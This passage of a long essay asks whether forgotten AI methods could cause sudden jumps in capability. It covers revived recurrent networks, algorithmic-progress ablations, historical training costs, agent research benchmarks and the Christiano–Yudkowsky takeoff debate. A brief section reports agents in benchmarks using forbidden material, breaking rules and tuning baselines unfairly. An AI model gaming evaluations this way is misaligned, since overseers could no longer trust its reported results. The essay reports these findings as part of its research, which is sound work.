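| 16 | 0.28 to 0.78 times |
| 256 | 0.84 to 0.99 times |
| 4,096 | 0.98 to 1.38 times |
| 65,536 | 1.41 to 9.21 times |

In 2017, a researcher training a model to translate sentences of 20 or 30 words would have found that the scan slowed training. The transformer appeared that year and did very well on the same task.

### How the revived networks compare at scale

Larger experiments have since tested recurrent networks more fairly. In *ParaRNN* (2025), Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple trained these networks in parallel while keeping the gates' dependence on the old state. Their program guesses all the states at once, measures how far each guess is from what the formula requires, and corrects them all together with a parallel scan. Three rounds of correction were enough. This made training up to 665 times as fast as going word by word, and let the team train LSTMs and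 GRUs with about 7 billion weights.

They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The LSTM scored 9.16 and the GRU 9.19. A transformer of similar size scored 9.55, and Mamba2, a later version of Mamba, scored 8.62. With 400 million weights, the transformer had still been ahead of the LSTM and the GRU.

The older dependence was also worth keeping for some tasks. A single LSTM or GRU layer learned to tell perfectly whether a string of ones and zeros had an odd or even number of ones. A single transformer layer was right 53% of the time and a Mamba2 layer 51%, barely better than chance.

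These LSTMs differ somewhat from those of 1997, and newer ideas contributed a good deal to their success. To limit the computation needed for the corrections, Danieli and colleagues let each number in the state depend on its own previous value but not on those of the other numbers. They also replaced the attention in a modern transformer with the LSTM and added two components from Mamba.

Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, ran the largest comparison, with 672 training runs and networks of 80 million to 7 billion weights. Their modernised LSTM made fewer errors than a transformer at every amount of compute they tried. Its central operation needs less computation than attention, which leaves more for the rest of the network. Hochreiter is a co-author, and some of the team work for NXAI, a company that develops the design. The team trained both kinds of network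 with a recipe derived from the one for their LSTM, and the transformer was a standard design from 2023, so a transformer specialist might have narrowed the gap.

How much of the 1997 method remains is also debatable. In the tested version, the gates no longer depend on the previous state, and information is stored in a grid of numbers that the model reads with a query. This design is closer to Schmidhuber's 1991 fast weight programmer than to an LSTM.

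Whether an updated recurrent network beats a transformer can depend on which transformer score it is compared with. *Efficient Sparse Selective-Update RNNs for Long-Range Sequence Modeling* (2026) reports a perplexity of 19.20 (lower is better) for a modified GRU with 45 million weights on a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. It lists two scores for a transformer of the same size, 24.78 from earlier work and 18.44. The GRU is well ahead of the first but slightly behind the second. Another recent recurrent design, in *M²RNN* (2026), came within 0.06 percentage points of Mamba-2's average accuracy on a set of language tests, both at 410 million weights and in a 7-billion-weight network.

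Recurrent networks were well known for twenty years. They lost ground partly because they ran poorly on graphics chips, an example of Hooker's hardware lottery, but clever programming has removed much of that disadvantage. The resulting networks are about as good as transformers and need less computation on long texts. They give engineers a usable alternative but have not greatly expanded what AI systems can do.

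### Improvements that shrink when someone else tests them

Re-tests of newer methods have often been disappointing. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tried many published modifications of the transformer in one shared program and found that most made no meaningful difference. Most of those that did help were either minor changes or had originally been developed in that same program. In 2025 Wen and colleagues re-tested optimisers and found that careful tuning of AdamW shrank its rivals' claimed lead.

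Such results make a hidden method less likely, since many methods with a published success turn out to be of little use. But Narang's finding about the shared program could also mean that some modifications depend, as PPO did, on details of their inventors' code that outsiders leave out.

Improvements can also overlap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured four refinements added to the transformer since 2017. Multiplying their separate benefits suggests that a modern transformer should need 3.55 times less compute than an early one, but when the team removed all four at once, the difference was only 1.33 times. They compared this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which would run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together. Removing one part from a finished system therefore exaggerates its contribution.

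The same team tested plain gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, which researchers had long believed was inherently bad at training transformers. With settings that another group published in 2025, it needed only 1.67 times as much compute as AdamW, though it was much less stable.

### How the transformer's lead grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an estimate from an earlier study by Anson Ho and others, which found that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If that estimate is right, going back to the old algorithms should remove the efficiency gain.

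They measured each change by its compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs, for the same result

If an old method needs 800 units of compute and a new one reaches the same score with 100, the gain is 8.

In their ablations, they took a small transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an older version, tuned the learning rate again and trained the network until it reached a fixed target. The target was a loss of 5.3, where loss measures how badly the model predicts the next word fragment. That is a very weak target, equivalent to a perplexity of about 200. Most changes were worth little:

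| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Newer way of encoding word order | 1.44 |
| Newer type of unit | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |
| Normalising before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |

A modern transformer with all the newer parts beat an LSTM by a factor of 7.9. Adding generous published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into fragments, and networks that use only some of their weights at a time brought the total to about 76. The factor of 22,000 that the researchers were looking for is nearly 300 times larger.

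They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights for the transformers and about 20 million for the LSTMs, and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute C. No model can get the loss below a certain floor, because text is partly unpredictable. They put the floor at 1.9 and found

LSTM: loss above the floor = 39.7 ÷ C^0.067

transformer: loss above the floor = 86.2 ÷ C^0.093

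The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows because its exponent is larger. Setting the two losses equal shows that the transformer's compute-equivalent gain is proportional to C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so the gain nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C. This makes the transformer a scale-dependent improvement over the LSTM. Early and modern transformers had almost the same exponent (0.089 and 0.093), so the later refinements help by about the same factor at any scale.

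| Point of comparison | Transformer's gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 | 7.9 |
| Loss of 4.4 | 29 |
| Typical compute of 2017 | about 77 |

Extending the curves to 2023 levels of compute and including the smaller improvements gave a total gain of about 3,360-fold. That total is a product of several factors, including 352 from the move from LSTMs to early transformers and 3.7 from a change in how developers divide compute between bigger networks and more text.

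That change needed no new technique. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule that favoured bigger networks. Later work found that they had got it wrong because their networks were small, they had left some weights out of the count, and they had used one setting unsuitably at every size. DeepMind corrected the rule in 2022. A well-funded laboratory had published a costly tuning mistake, and for two years anyone who ran the right experiment could have found a better recipe. Gundlach and colleagues caution that nobody knows how many developers followed the first rule.

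### The limits of extrapolating from small models

Only the first row of the last table seems to lie safely within the measured range. Judging by the published settings, the largest LSTM run used roughly 10¹⁷ operations, but the fitted LSTM curve doesn't reach a loss of 4.4 until about 10¹⁸. The 2023 figure extrapolates the curves by about five orders of magnitude.

Extending a curve that far magnifies small errors. Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller while keeping the curves matched to the loss they had measured at 10¹⁶ operations. The total gain for 2023 then ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without keeping the curves matched to that loss, the gain ranged from 17 to more than two million.

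The comparison may also have understated how well LSTMs can perform. The LSTM tested had a single layer, and although the team tuned its learning rate carefully, researchers have spent many years learning to scale transformers and hardly any learning to scale LSTMs. The settings recommended in 2017 would have performed even worse. In one small network, those settings, which include dropout, gave a loss of 6.5, and removing dropout cut it to 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues accept that undiscovered "golden" settings might shrink the gap or change its slope.

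The experiments at Apple add to that doubt. An LSTM that is 352 times less efficient than a transformer should lose badly at 7 billion weights, but Danieli's team found that theirs beat the transformer. Their LSTM sits in a deep modern framework, while the one Gundlach and colleagues tested is a single old-fashioned layer. Some of the advantage that Gundlach and colleagues measured therefore probably comes from the framework and not from attention.

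### Would a small laboratory have noticed?

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that researchers might have to spend heavily before they can recognise a scale-dependent improvement, because it may look modest in a small test. Some methods might even do worse than the baseline at small scale and better at large scale.

However, a gain of 7.9 is much larger than the 1.4 that Wen and colleagues measured for the best new optimisers, and any careful tester would notice it. At that point the transformer needed only about 10¹⁵ operations, a five-hundredth of what AlexNet used in 2012, so anyone who could train AlexNet could have seen the transformer's advantage if they had had one to test. A small laboratory can also train at several sizes and compare the slopes to see whether a gap is widening, even if it is not yet large. Gundlach's team ran its final experiments in three days on eight graphics chips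 of a type that Nvidia introduced in 2017.

The same test would have been impractical in 1991, when Schmidhuber described fast weights, because 10¹⁵ operations would have taken about 48 years at the speed of LeCun's Sun workstation. If we extend the two curves downwards, which is as risky as extending them upwards, they cross at around 10¹³ operations, or six months on the Sun. In any shorter test, the transformer would have looked worse than the LSTM. A researcher of that time could have missed a method like this for lack of computing power, but that explanation has become weaker with each new generation of chips.

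The transformer is one example, and another method could overtake its baseline at any amount of compute. If that happens only at 10²² operations, no affordable test will show the new method ahead, although smaller tests might still show it improving faster as compute increases.

Cunningham, an economist at the AI evaluator METR, and eight co-authors offer another explanation of why progress has favoured large scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, agree that Gundlach's team has refuted the usual assumption that better algorithms help equally at every size. They illustrate the opposite extreme with a formula in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute:

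capability = (A or T, whichever is smaller) × T

With T = 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Improving A further, even to 1,000, does not increase capability without more compute.

But they suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because growing compute made those algorithms worth finding. If there had been little compute, nobody would have had a reason to look for them or been able to check that they worked. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

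This reply changes where we should expect to find hidden methods. If the field has followed the growth of compute, it may have neglected methods that work well with very little, which are the ones a lone inventor could have built and which take the least computing power to check. The Tiny Recursive Model may be an example, since a single researcher got it to beat much larger systems on certain puzzles. Cunningham and colleagues also report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years, which suggests that progress at a fixed scale can be fast. Matching GPT-2 is a much harder target than a loss of 5.3, so this figure doesn't contradict the small gains in the ablations, but it makes those gains a poor guide to what is possible.

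### What a modern training run would have cost

Training a large AI model in 2026 takes around 10²⁶ operations. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* estimates, in today's dollars, what that many operations would have cost in earlier years. One of its two writers, Alex Fogelson, also worked on the Gundlach study.

The cost estimate for 1946 is based on ENIAC, the US Army's first general-purpose electronic computer, which did about 500 operations a second. ENIAC's construction cost plus nine years of electricity, divided by the number of operations it could do in that time, gives a cost per operation. Scaled up to the full computation, that comes to about $9 billion trillion, or 70 million times the present output of the world economy. The estimate for 2012 is based on Titan, then the world's fastest supercomputer, and assumes that it would run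 at a quarter of its top speed. The cost is $12 billion, enough to pay for about 67 Titans running for seven years. In 2026, renting Nvidia's H100 chips at $1.50 an hour reduces the cost to $105 million.

The price therefore fell about 720 billion-fold in the first 66 years and 114-fold in the next 14. (MIT FutureTech wrote "719 trillion-fold" for the first period, but its own figures give billions.) Part of the recent fall comes from lower precision, since the H100's speed is for less precise arithmetic than Titan's.

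The same prices per operation give a rough idea of when smaller demonstrations became affordable:

| Amount of training | 1946 | 2012 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's postcode reader of 1989 (1.7 × 10¹¹ operations) | $15 million | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| An LSTM trained to a loss of 5.3 (about 10¹⁶) | $900 billion | about $1 | about 1 cent |
| The larger transformer of 2017 (2 × 10¹⁹) | $1.8 quadrillion | $2,400 | $21 |
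| A large model of 2026 (10²⁶) | $9 billion trillion | $12 billion | $105 million |

These are bulk prices for a single successful run, and finding the right settings could easily multiply them by a hundred. Even so, an inventor in 2012 with a modest research grant could have paid for one successful run of a method that needed no more training than the first transformers.

MIT FutureTech concludes that inefficient hardware held AI back for most of its history. Many of the basic ideas existed by the 1960s, and with more compute researchers would probably have found the missing ones sooner, because impressive results would have guided their search. The $12 billion estimate leaves out the cost of finding those ideas and of the training text. Nobody had the transformer in 2012. If the extrapolated 3,360-fold gain is roughly right and applies to a run of this size, matching a 2026 model with 2012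 language methods would have cost about $40 trillion instead of $12 billion.

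## Whether AI systems can now supply the missing engineering

For most of AI's history, an inventor who couldn't program well had to find someone who could and who also believed in the idea. An AI agent can now do much of the programming. An agent is a language model that uses a computer to write a program, run it, read the results or error messages and try again without waiting for a person. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Building a method from its inventor's description is often a task of this kind.

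### Rebuilding a method from its description

The most direct test of that task dates from April 2025, when *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 papers from a leading AI conference and told them to write the code from scratch and reproduce the results. The agents could search the web but could not look at the original code. The team worked with an author of each paper to break the job into 8,316 small requirements. Some cover whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the result matches the paper's. An agent's score is the weighted share of requirements it meets. A language model graded the attempts because a person needed tens of hours to grade each one.

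The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with machine-learning doctorates scored 41.4% after 48 hours (counting the best of three attempts), compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1 model. Agents were better at writing plausible code than at getting results from it. o1 scored 43.4% across the papers when only its code was marked, without being run. The agents' finished programs ran for an average of five and a half minutes, although the limit was 12 hours, so many probably skipped most of the experiments.

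These papers were also easier to reproduce than a forgotten thesis would be, because they were recent and their authors supplied notes clarifying anything vague. Karpathy had no such help with the 1989 digit reader and had to guess where the decimal points belonged.

But the scores are a poor guide to agents in late 2026. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a failure is evidence about one model on one date, while a measured ability doesn't go out of date in the same way.

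### Benchmarks and real work in late 2026

METR tracks AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

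AI systems did worse on tasks where someone had to judge the quality of the work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR has also tried to measure how much a better model helps a person. Its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours of active working time to make a training program run faster, with help from either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the result shows only how much more the newer model helped than the older one.

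Inside a company the numbers are lower. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also depends on the type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The 25% figure matters for methods poorly suited to ordinary chips, because they may need equally specialised code to run at a useful speed.

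Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do. He calculates that, at 80% reliability rather than 50%, estimates based on METR's benchmark put the length of tasks OpenAI's agents can complete at 33 times the real figure, and Google's at 41 times. He attributes this to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark. Real assignments are messier, and some may be impossible. Failures on impossible assignments would lower the agents' success rate without showing that they are bad engineers.

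Building a method that no one has shown to work is partly like a benchmark task and partly like real work. A score above a strong baseline shows that the method works, so the agent can stop. After a poor score, the agent has to judge whether the idea or the program is at fault, much as Hinton did when he nearly gave up on backpropagation.

### When the agent also has to find the idea

Some tests give an agent a problem and leave it to invent the method. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five prominent papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code, leaving the data, the scoring program and the baselines. An agent had up to 24 hours on one graphics chip to beat the baselines. The five papers' original results showed what human experts had achieved.

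An agent using GPT-5, a 2025 model, tried each problem three times. It completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average and beat the baselines in one of the 15 runs. In that run, on a problem about explaining predictions from time series, it also did better than the human authors. Its progress usually stalled after about nine hours. Agents using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

Garikaparthi and colleagues list impatience, poor use of time and overconfidence in weak hypotheses among the recurring failures. Overconfidence is the most worrying for an inventor who relies on an agent, because the inventor and the agent may reinforce each other's confidence in a weak idea. Impatience is bad for the idea itself, because an agent that moves on after a quick failure leaves a negative result from a badly built test, which should hardly change anyone's mind.

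Still, ResearchGym leaves the agent to come up with a method, which an inventor with a hidden method has already done. An agent that scores low on it could still be able to build a method that somebody explains to it.

### Ten weeks of research by one agent

In an August 2026 case study, *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin gave one agent much more time to improve an unusual transformer for images. Most such networks use attention to compare places in a picture, but this one could use it only to compare channels (the outputs of different pattern detectors), so the agent couldn't simply copy a standard recipe.

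The agent chose each experiment, wrote the code and interpreted the result. It changed one thing at a time, kept the change if the score improved and otherwise undid it. Over ten weeks it tested about 100 ideas and used about 2,400 hours of GPU time. It turned a weak network into one that was strong for its size on small image datasets, though the network remained below the state of the art on the much larger ImageNet.

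One of the earliest ideas produced about 80% of the improvement on CIFAR-10. Dozens of later experiments made little progress until the researchers let the agent search the literature and change the code more freely. They changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which one helped. The agent rediscovered several well-known results by itself but missed others named in its instructions. It also found that one standard design choice was wrong for this type of network.

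Most of the agent's ideas were small and safe. Safdar and Saadeldin blame this mainly on a rule to keep only changes that helped immediately, which the agent followed faithfully. It also became more cautious after bold ideas failed and relied on papers it already knew.

That rule would seriously hinder a search for hidden methods. If an idea needs three companion techniques before it shows any benefit, the agent adds the first, measures no improvement and removes it. The researchers suggest setting aside part of the budget for bold ideas and letting the agent develop separate branches, but they haven't yet tested whether this helps.

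People also had more influence on the research than the phrase "one agent" implies. They chose the problem, intervened when progress stalled, and later gave the agent five examples of bold directions it might try. Its remaining ideas included versions of all five. This is only one run of one agent, but it suggests that an agent told to explore may stay close to the ideas in its instructions.

### Predicting which experiments will work

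An agent can propose experiments much faster than anyone can afford to run them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, therefore tested whether a language model could predict the results before the experiments were run. They collected 2,653 records of real experiments from nine research projects, which used 171,862 hours on H100 chips. Each record describes a change to an AI system and how much it helped or hurt. The model read some of the records and predicted the effects of changes it had not seen.

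In five of the projects, reading earlier records from the same project raised the average rank correlation between predicted and real results from 0.506 to 0.774. Records from other projects helped less, raising the average from 0.628 to 0.729 across five language-model training projects.

Wang and colleagues tried 13 language models on one project and found that having records of past experience mattered more than the choice of model. The weakest model with these records beat the strongest without them. Telling a model to think for longer helped only slightly.

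The predictions also led to better choices. When an agent could run only 24 experiments, its best improvement was 15.8% larger with records from the same project and 11.6% larger with records from other projects.

One prediction shows why a language model can do better than a simple comparison with past results. The optimiser Muon had improved training in several projects, so a statistical method based on similar past experiments predicted that a variant of Muon would help in another project, Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. The language model predicted almost exactly how much worse, even without the records of past experiments.

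These results are better than the expert guesses about competing methods would suggest, but the tasks differ. Many of the changes here were adjustments to familiar systems, and the language models studied in the training projects had fewer than 200 million weights. A hidden method may resemble nothing in the records, or it may resemble something that failed because of bad engineering, in which case the records could lead a model to rank it too low. Anyone looking for hidden methods should therefore spend some of the budget on candidates that the model predicts will fail.

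### Re-testing old ideas in bulk

Agents greatly change the earlier estimate that one engineer would need about four years to test 200 old methods. If agents made ten attempts at each method, and each attempt took 24 hours on one chip (ResearchGym's limit), the work would take 48,000 chip-hours and cost about $72,000 at $1.50 an hour. With 100 chips, it would take 20 days. ResearchGym's runs also cost $10 to $20 each in language-model fees, which would add $20,000 to $40,000. Stronger agents can cost far more. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some AI researchers run up bills of up to $23,000 a day.

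A search like this would be useful even if it found nothing, because every competent failure makes a method less likely to work. If p is the chance that a method works before testing, and s is the chance that one attempt builds a working method properly, then

chance that it works after n failures = p(1 − s)ⁿ ÷ (p(1 − s)ⁿ + 1 − p)

As an invented example, if a method has a 1% chance of working (p), and each independent attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding if the method works (s), then after ten failures the chance that it works falls to about 0.1%.

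That assumes the attempts are independent, but attempts by ten copies of one agent are not. The copies have the same training, including the same papers, and may misread the same sentence in the same way. Suppose the agent always makes a fatal mistake with half of the working methods and succeeds 40% of the time with the rest. Its average success rate is still 20%, but ten failures now lower the chance only to about 0.5%. Using agents from different companies, with different instructions, would help. But agents that all tend to use familiar techniques could test thousands of old ideas and repeatedly overlook the same kind of idea.

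Bulk testing would also produce false successes. An agent told to beat a baseline may tune the new method carefully and the baseline hardly at all, or it may cheat. Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of their 646 runs because agents had used forbidden material. In *1GC-7RC*, Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026) had seven agents build small AI models from scratch in 245 short runs. They locked the scoring program and audited what each agent had done, and they also found rule-breaking. Their human reference scores came from published papers with different conditions, so the study doesn't show whether the agents beat people.

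Someone then has to check the successes. A survey of 637 scientists, cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira, found that 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. An old AI method is easier to check than a new theory in one respect, because a second team can run the program on fresh data. Agents can also do some of this checking, provided they write new code.

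### What agents cannot supply

An agent can make a program more efficient but can't supply the chips to run it. The experiments in Wang and colleagues' records averaged 65 chip-hours, or about $100 each at the same price. A training run on the scale of a large 2026 model costs about a million times as much. For a few thousand dollars, agents can compare a method with its baseline at several small sizes, but they can't detect an advantage that appears only in very large runs.

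Agents also need a description of the method to work from. They can fill gaps in a vague one, but the more they invent, the less we can learn about the original idea from a failure. If the inventor never wrote down the decisive detail, an agent has to rediscover it. If the method needs a companion technique that nobody has invented, the agent has to invent it, which is the harder problem posed in ResearchGym.

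AI agents can help a living inventor more than they can help a forgotten paper. The forum commenter whose letters to experts went unanswered could now ask an agent to write the working code that an open contest requires. A forgotten paper has no one to make that request until somebody finds it and thinks it worth testing. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale them up, so an inventor whose method needs an expensive run must still persuade whoever controls the chips.

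## Whether a hidden method would produce a sudden jump

Finding a hidden method would not necessarily cause a jump in what AI can do, and jumps can have other causes. Diffusion models came close to being a hidden method for five years, but when Ho's team got excellent pictures out of them in 2020, the best rival methods were already nearly as good. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was a jump without a hidden method. It beat a professional player in October 2015, years before most specialists expected, but it came from a well-funded company and mostly combined known techniques.

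People who study the risks of AI have argued about sudden jumps since at least 2008. They call the subject takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The same arguments apply to smaller jumps.

### Why a worse version usually comes first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, makes the main case for gradual progress. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Scott Alexander, 2022) traces it to an essay Christiano wrote in 2018. Christiano argued that for most things, it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version than the thing itself. If the thing is valuable, many people are trying to make it, and if the worse version is nearly as useful, somebody will make that version first.

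Christiano turned this into a prediction about the world economy, which doubles about every 25 years (growth of just under 3% a year). He expects AI to speed this up enormously, but in stages. He expects output to double over a complete four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles within one year. He put the chance of a faster takeoff at about 30%.

The argument depends on many people working on the same problem. Hardly anyone is working on a hidden method, so nobody will have built a slightly worse version of it, but thousands of people are working on the tasks it would perform. If somebody revived a forgotten method for planning, for example, it would have to compete with language models that already plan. Outsiders would notice its improvement over those models, not over its inventor's failed first attempt.

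### What the Wright brothers knew

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated this with Christiano in September 2021. Yudkowsky agrees that every invention has precursors, but denies that a precursor with 95% of the ideas must have even 10% of the effect. He pointed out that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

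Alexander illustrates the point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The rate of progress was the same in both years, but only people measuring the right thing would have known.

Yudkowsky also thinks inventors sometimes have what the investor Peter Thiel calls a secret, something important that other people could find out but haven't. Yudkowsky's example is the Wright brothers. Their aeroplane flew in December 1903, whereas earlier powered machines had not, and no previous model flew 80% as well.

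Christiano accepts that the Wrights knew a few things that others didn't. He thinks they could stay ahead because they had few competitors, and that this was because early aeroplanes were worth so little. Engineers had to improve aeroplanes greatly before they mattered, and by then aviation was an industry. According to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who took part in the debate, Christiano expects smooth progress in measures that many people are trying to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, but almost nobody was trying to improve the height that a powered machine could fly.

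The history supports Christiano on the size of the first step. The Wrights' glider had covered more than 600 feet in 1902, while their first powered flight covered only 120 feet and their longest that day covered 852. The history also supports Yudkowsky on how little outsiders knew. By October 1905 the brothers had flown 24 miles without landing, but they then stopped flying for more than two years while they looked for buyers, and many Europeans thought they were bluffing. They did not give a convincing demonstration until August 1908, in France. A working aeroplane therefore existed for nearly five years before most experts believed in it, and aeroplanes did not change how people crossed continents until long after that demonstration.

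According to Cotra, Christiano thinks AI's equivalent of the first flight has already happened, perhaps with AlexNet, and researchers are now doing the long work of improvement. Yudkowsky thought it was still to come.

Yudkowsky's favourite precedent for a real jump is the human brain. It has about four times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's and a broadly similar design, but humans are far more than four times better at science and engineering. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for these abilities, so it left easy improvements unmade. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department, and whose sales rise overnight when it does.

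This exchange suggests that a hidden method could cause the biggest jump in abilities that laboratories have worked on less. Laboratories are trying very hard to make models better at reasoning and programming, and have probably made most of the easy improvements. They have put much less work into some other abilities, such as learning continually on very little power, which Sutton's company wants to achieve. A forgotten method could be far ahead there because it would have little competition.

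### Whether new ideas jump or bend the trend

A commenter on LessWrong pressed Christiano on what counts as a crowded field. Few people were working on powered aeroplanes in 1903, but quite a few were working on flight more broadly, including balloons and airships. The commenter argued that if a small group built a transformative AI with an unfamiliar technology, a defender of Christiano could always say afterwards that AI was crowded but that technology was not. Someone else replied that this is to be expected, since progress looks jumpier the more narrowly we define a field, while jumps average out across a broad one. The commenter liked that answer but doubted that averaging is safe when a few inventions matter far more than the rest.

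The commenter then proposed dividing progress into "qualitatively new ideas" and gradual improvement of existing technology. New ideas are much harder to predict. They seldom cause an immediate jump, because turning an idea into a product takes a lot of detailed work, and the first working version is often only slightly better than what people already have. The rate of progress changes afterwards, so forecasts that extend the old trend become increasingly wrong. Turning an idea into a product takes less time in software, so the change in rate should come sooner there.

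Christiano agreed that not every technology grows out of an earlier one. His main objection was that a new method usually starts out worse than the old one and takes work to catch up. In a small field, nobody may notice the new method until it has overtaken the old one, but in a big field, people notice early and invest a significant fraction of what they were spending on the old method well before that point. He thought this was true of solar power, digital computers, deep learning and early cars. Forecasters can therefore track the smooth progress of both methods and estimate when the new one will overtake the old.

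The commenter answered that the date depends on whether we are watching for an idea on paper, a proof of concept, the best performer in laboratory tests or a commercial product. By the early 2020s deep learning had overtaken its rivals in the laboratory but not in most businesses. A dangerous AI might not need to become a commercial product. Even if a small team attracts heavy investment as soon as it shows something promising, nobody can predict years ahead when that team will appear. Christiano's own forecast left room for this, since he thought it reasonably likely that AI would look fairly different within 20 years, but unlikely within five.

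Another participant doubted that new ideas usually change the trend. The chip designer Jim Keller has described the steady shrinking of transistors as the result of a series of separate techniques, each of which works for a while and then stops producing gains. New ideas were needed just to keep the pace steady. If AI progress works the same way, a revived method might only replace an improvement that researchers would otherwise have found elsewhere.

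gwern took the side of the commenter, using horses as the example. Breeders made racehorses considerably faster after the mid-1800s, but anyone who had forecast transport from that trend would have missed the car. Christiano replied that poor cars existed long before good ones. Someone else answered that those poor cars had attracted little money, which left all the more room for quick improvement once investors changed their minds.

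### Two curves and the warning they give

*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* describes the key disagreement as whether most of the improvement in early AGI systems will come from existing systems moving along their present curves or from new systems arriving on much steeper ones. A simple model shows how much warning a steeper curve would give.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the established method scores 100 on some test and its score grows by 25% a year. A new method scores only 1, but its score multiplies by 2.5 each year. The new method's score starts at 1% of the old one's, and that share doubles every year. It reaches 64% after six years, and the new method overtakes the old one during the seventh.

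The best available score doesn't jump at the crossing, because the two methods' scores are equal there. But a year later it is twice what the old method could have reached, which puts it about three years ahead of the old trend. This faster rise after the crossing is the bend that the commenter described.

How much warning outsiders get depends on when they begin to watch. If s is the new method's share of the old one's score at that moment, then

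warning in years = log(1 ÷ s) ÷ log(yearly growth factor of the new method ÷ that of the old)

| Outsiders start to watch when the new method reaches | New method grows 2.5-fold a year | New method grows 12.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the old method's level | 6.6 years | 2 years |
| 10% | 3.3 years | 1 year |
| 50% | 1 year | 3.6 months |
| 90% | 8 weeks | 17 days |

Christiano in effect expects people in a big field to start watching in one of the upper rows. If they look only at winners, they start watching in the bottom row or below it.

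A hidden method doesn't fit the model neatly, because nobody is improving it. Its score stays at 1, or at zero if the program never ran, while chips get faster and other people invent the techniques it needs. When somebody rebuilds it with modern tools, it benefits from all those years of progress at once. It might then reach 50% or 150% of the established method's level, skipping most of the warning period. This is the best reason to expect a jump from a hidden method but not from an ordinary new one.

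The re-tests of old methods give only modest support to the idea that a hidden method would produce a sudden jump, since the rebuilt recurrent networks performed only about as well as transformers. Both had benefited from better chips and techniques.

Diffusion models show how much the apparent size of a jump depends on what the observer was following. In 2020 they improved greatly on earlier diffusion models, but they outperformed most of the leading image generation methods only slightly.

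### Jumps in the historical record

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology to inform forecasts about AI, has tried to find out how common sudden jumps are. It measures a jump by how many years earlier the progress arrived than expected from the previous trend. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of more than 100 years large.

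AlexNet shows how demanding this scale is. The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, then by 10.5 points when AlexNet won in 2012. At the earlier rate, the 2012 drop would have taken a little over four years, though that rate is based on only one year of change. AI Impacts examined AlexNet and did not include it in its list of large jumps, even though it led a whole field to change its methods.

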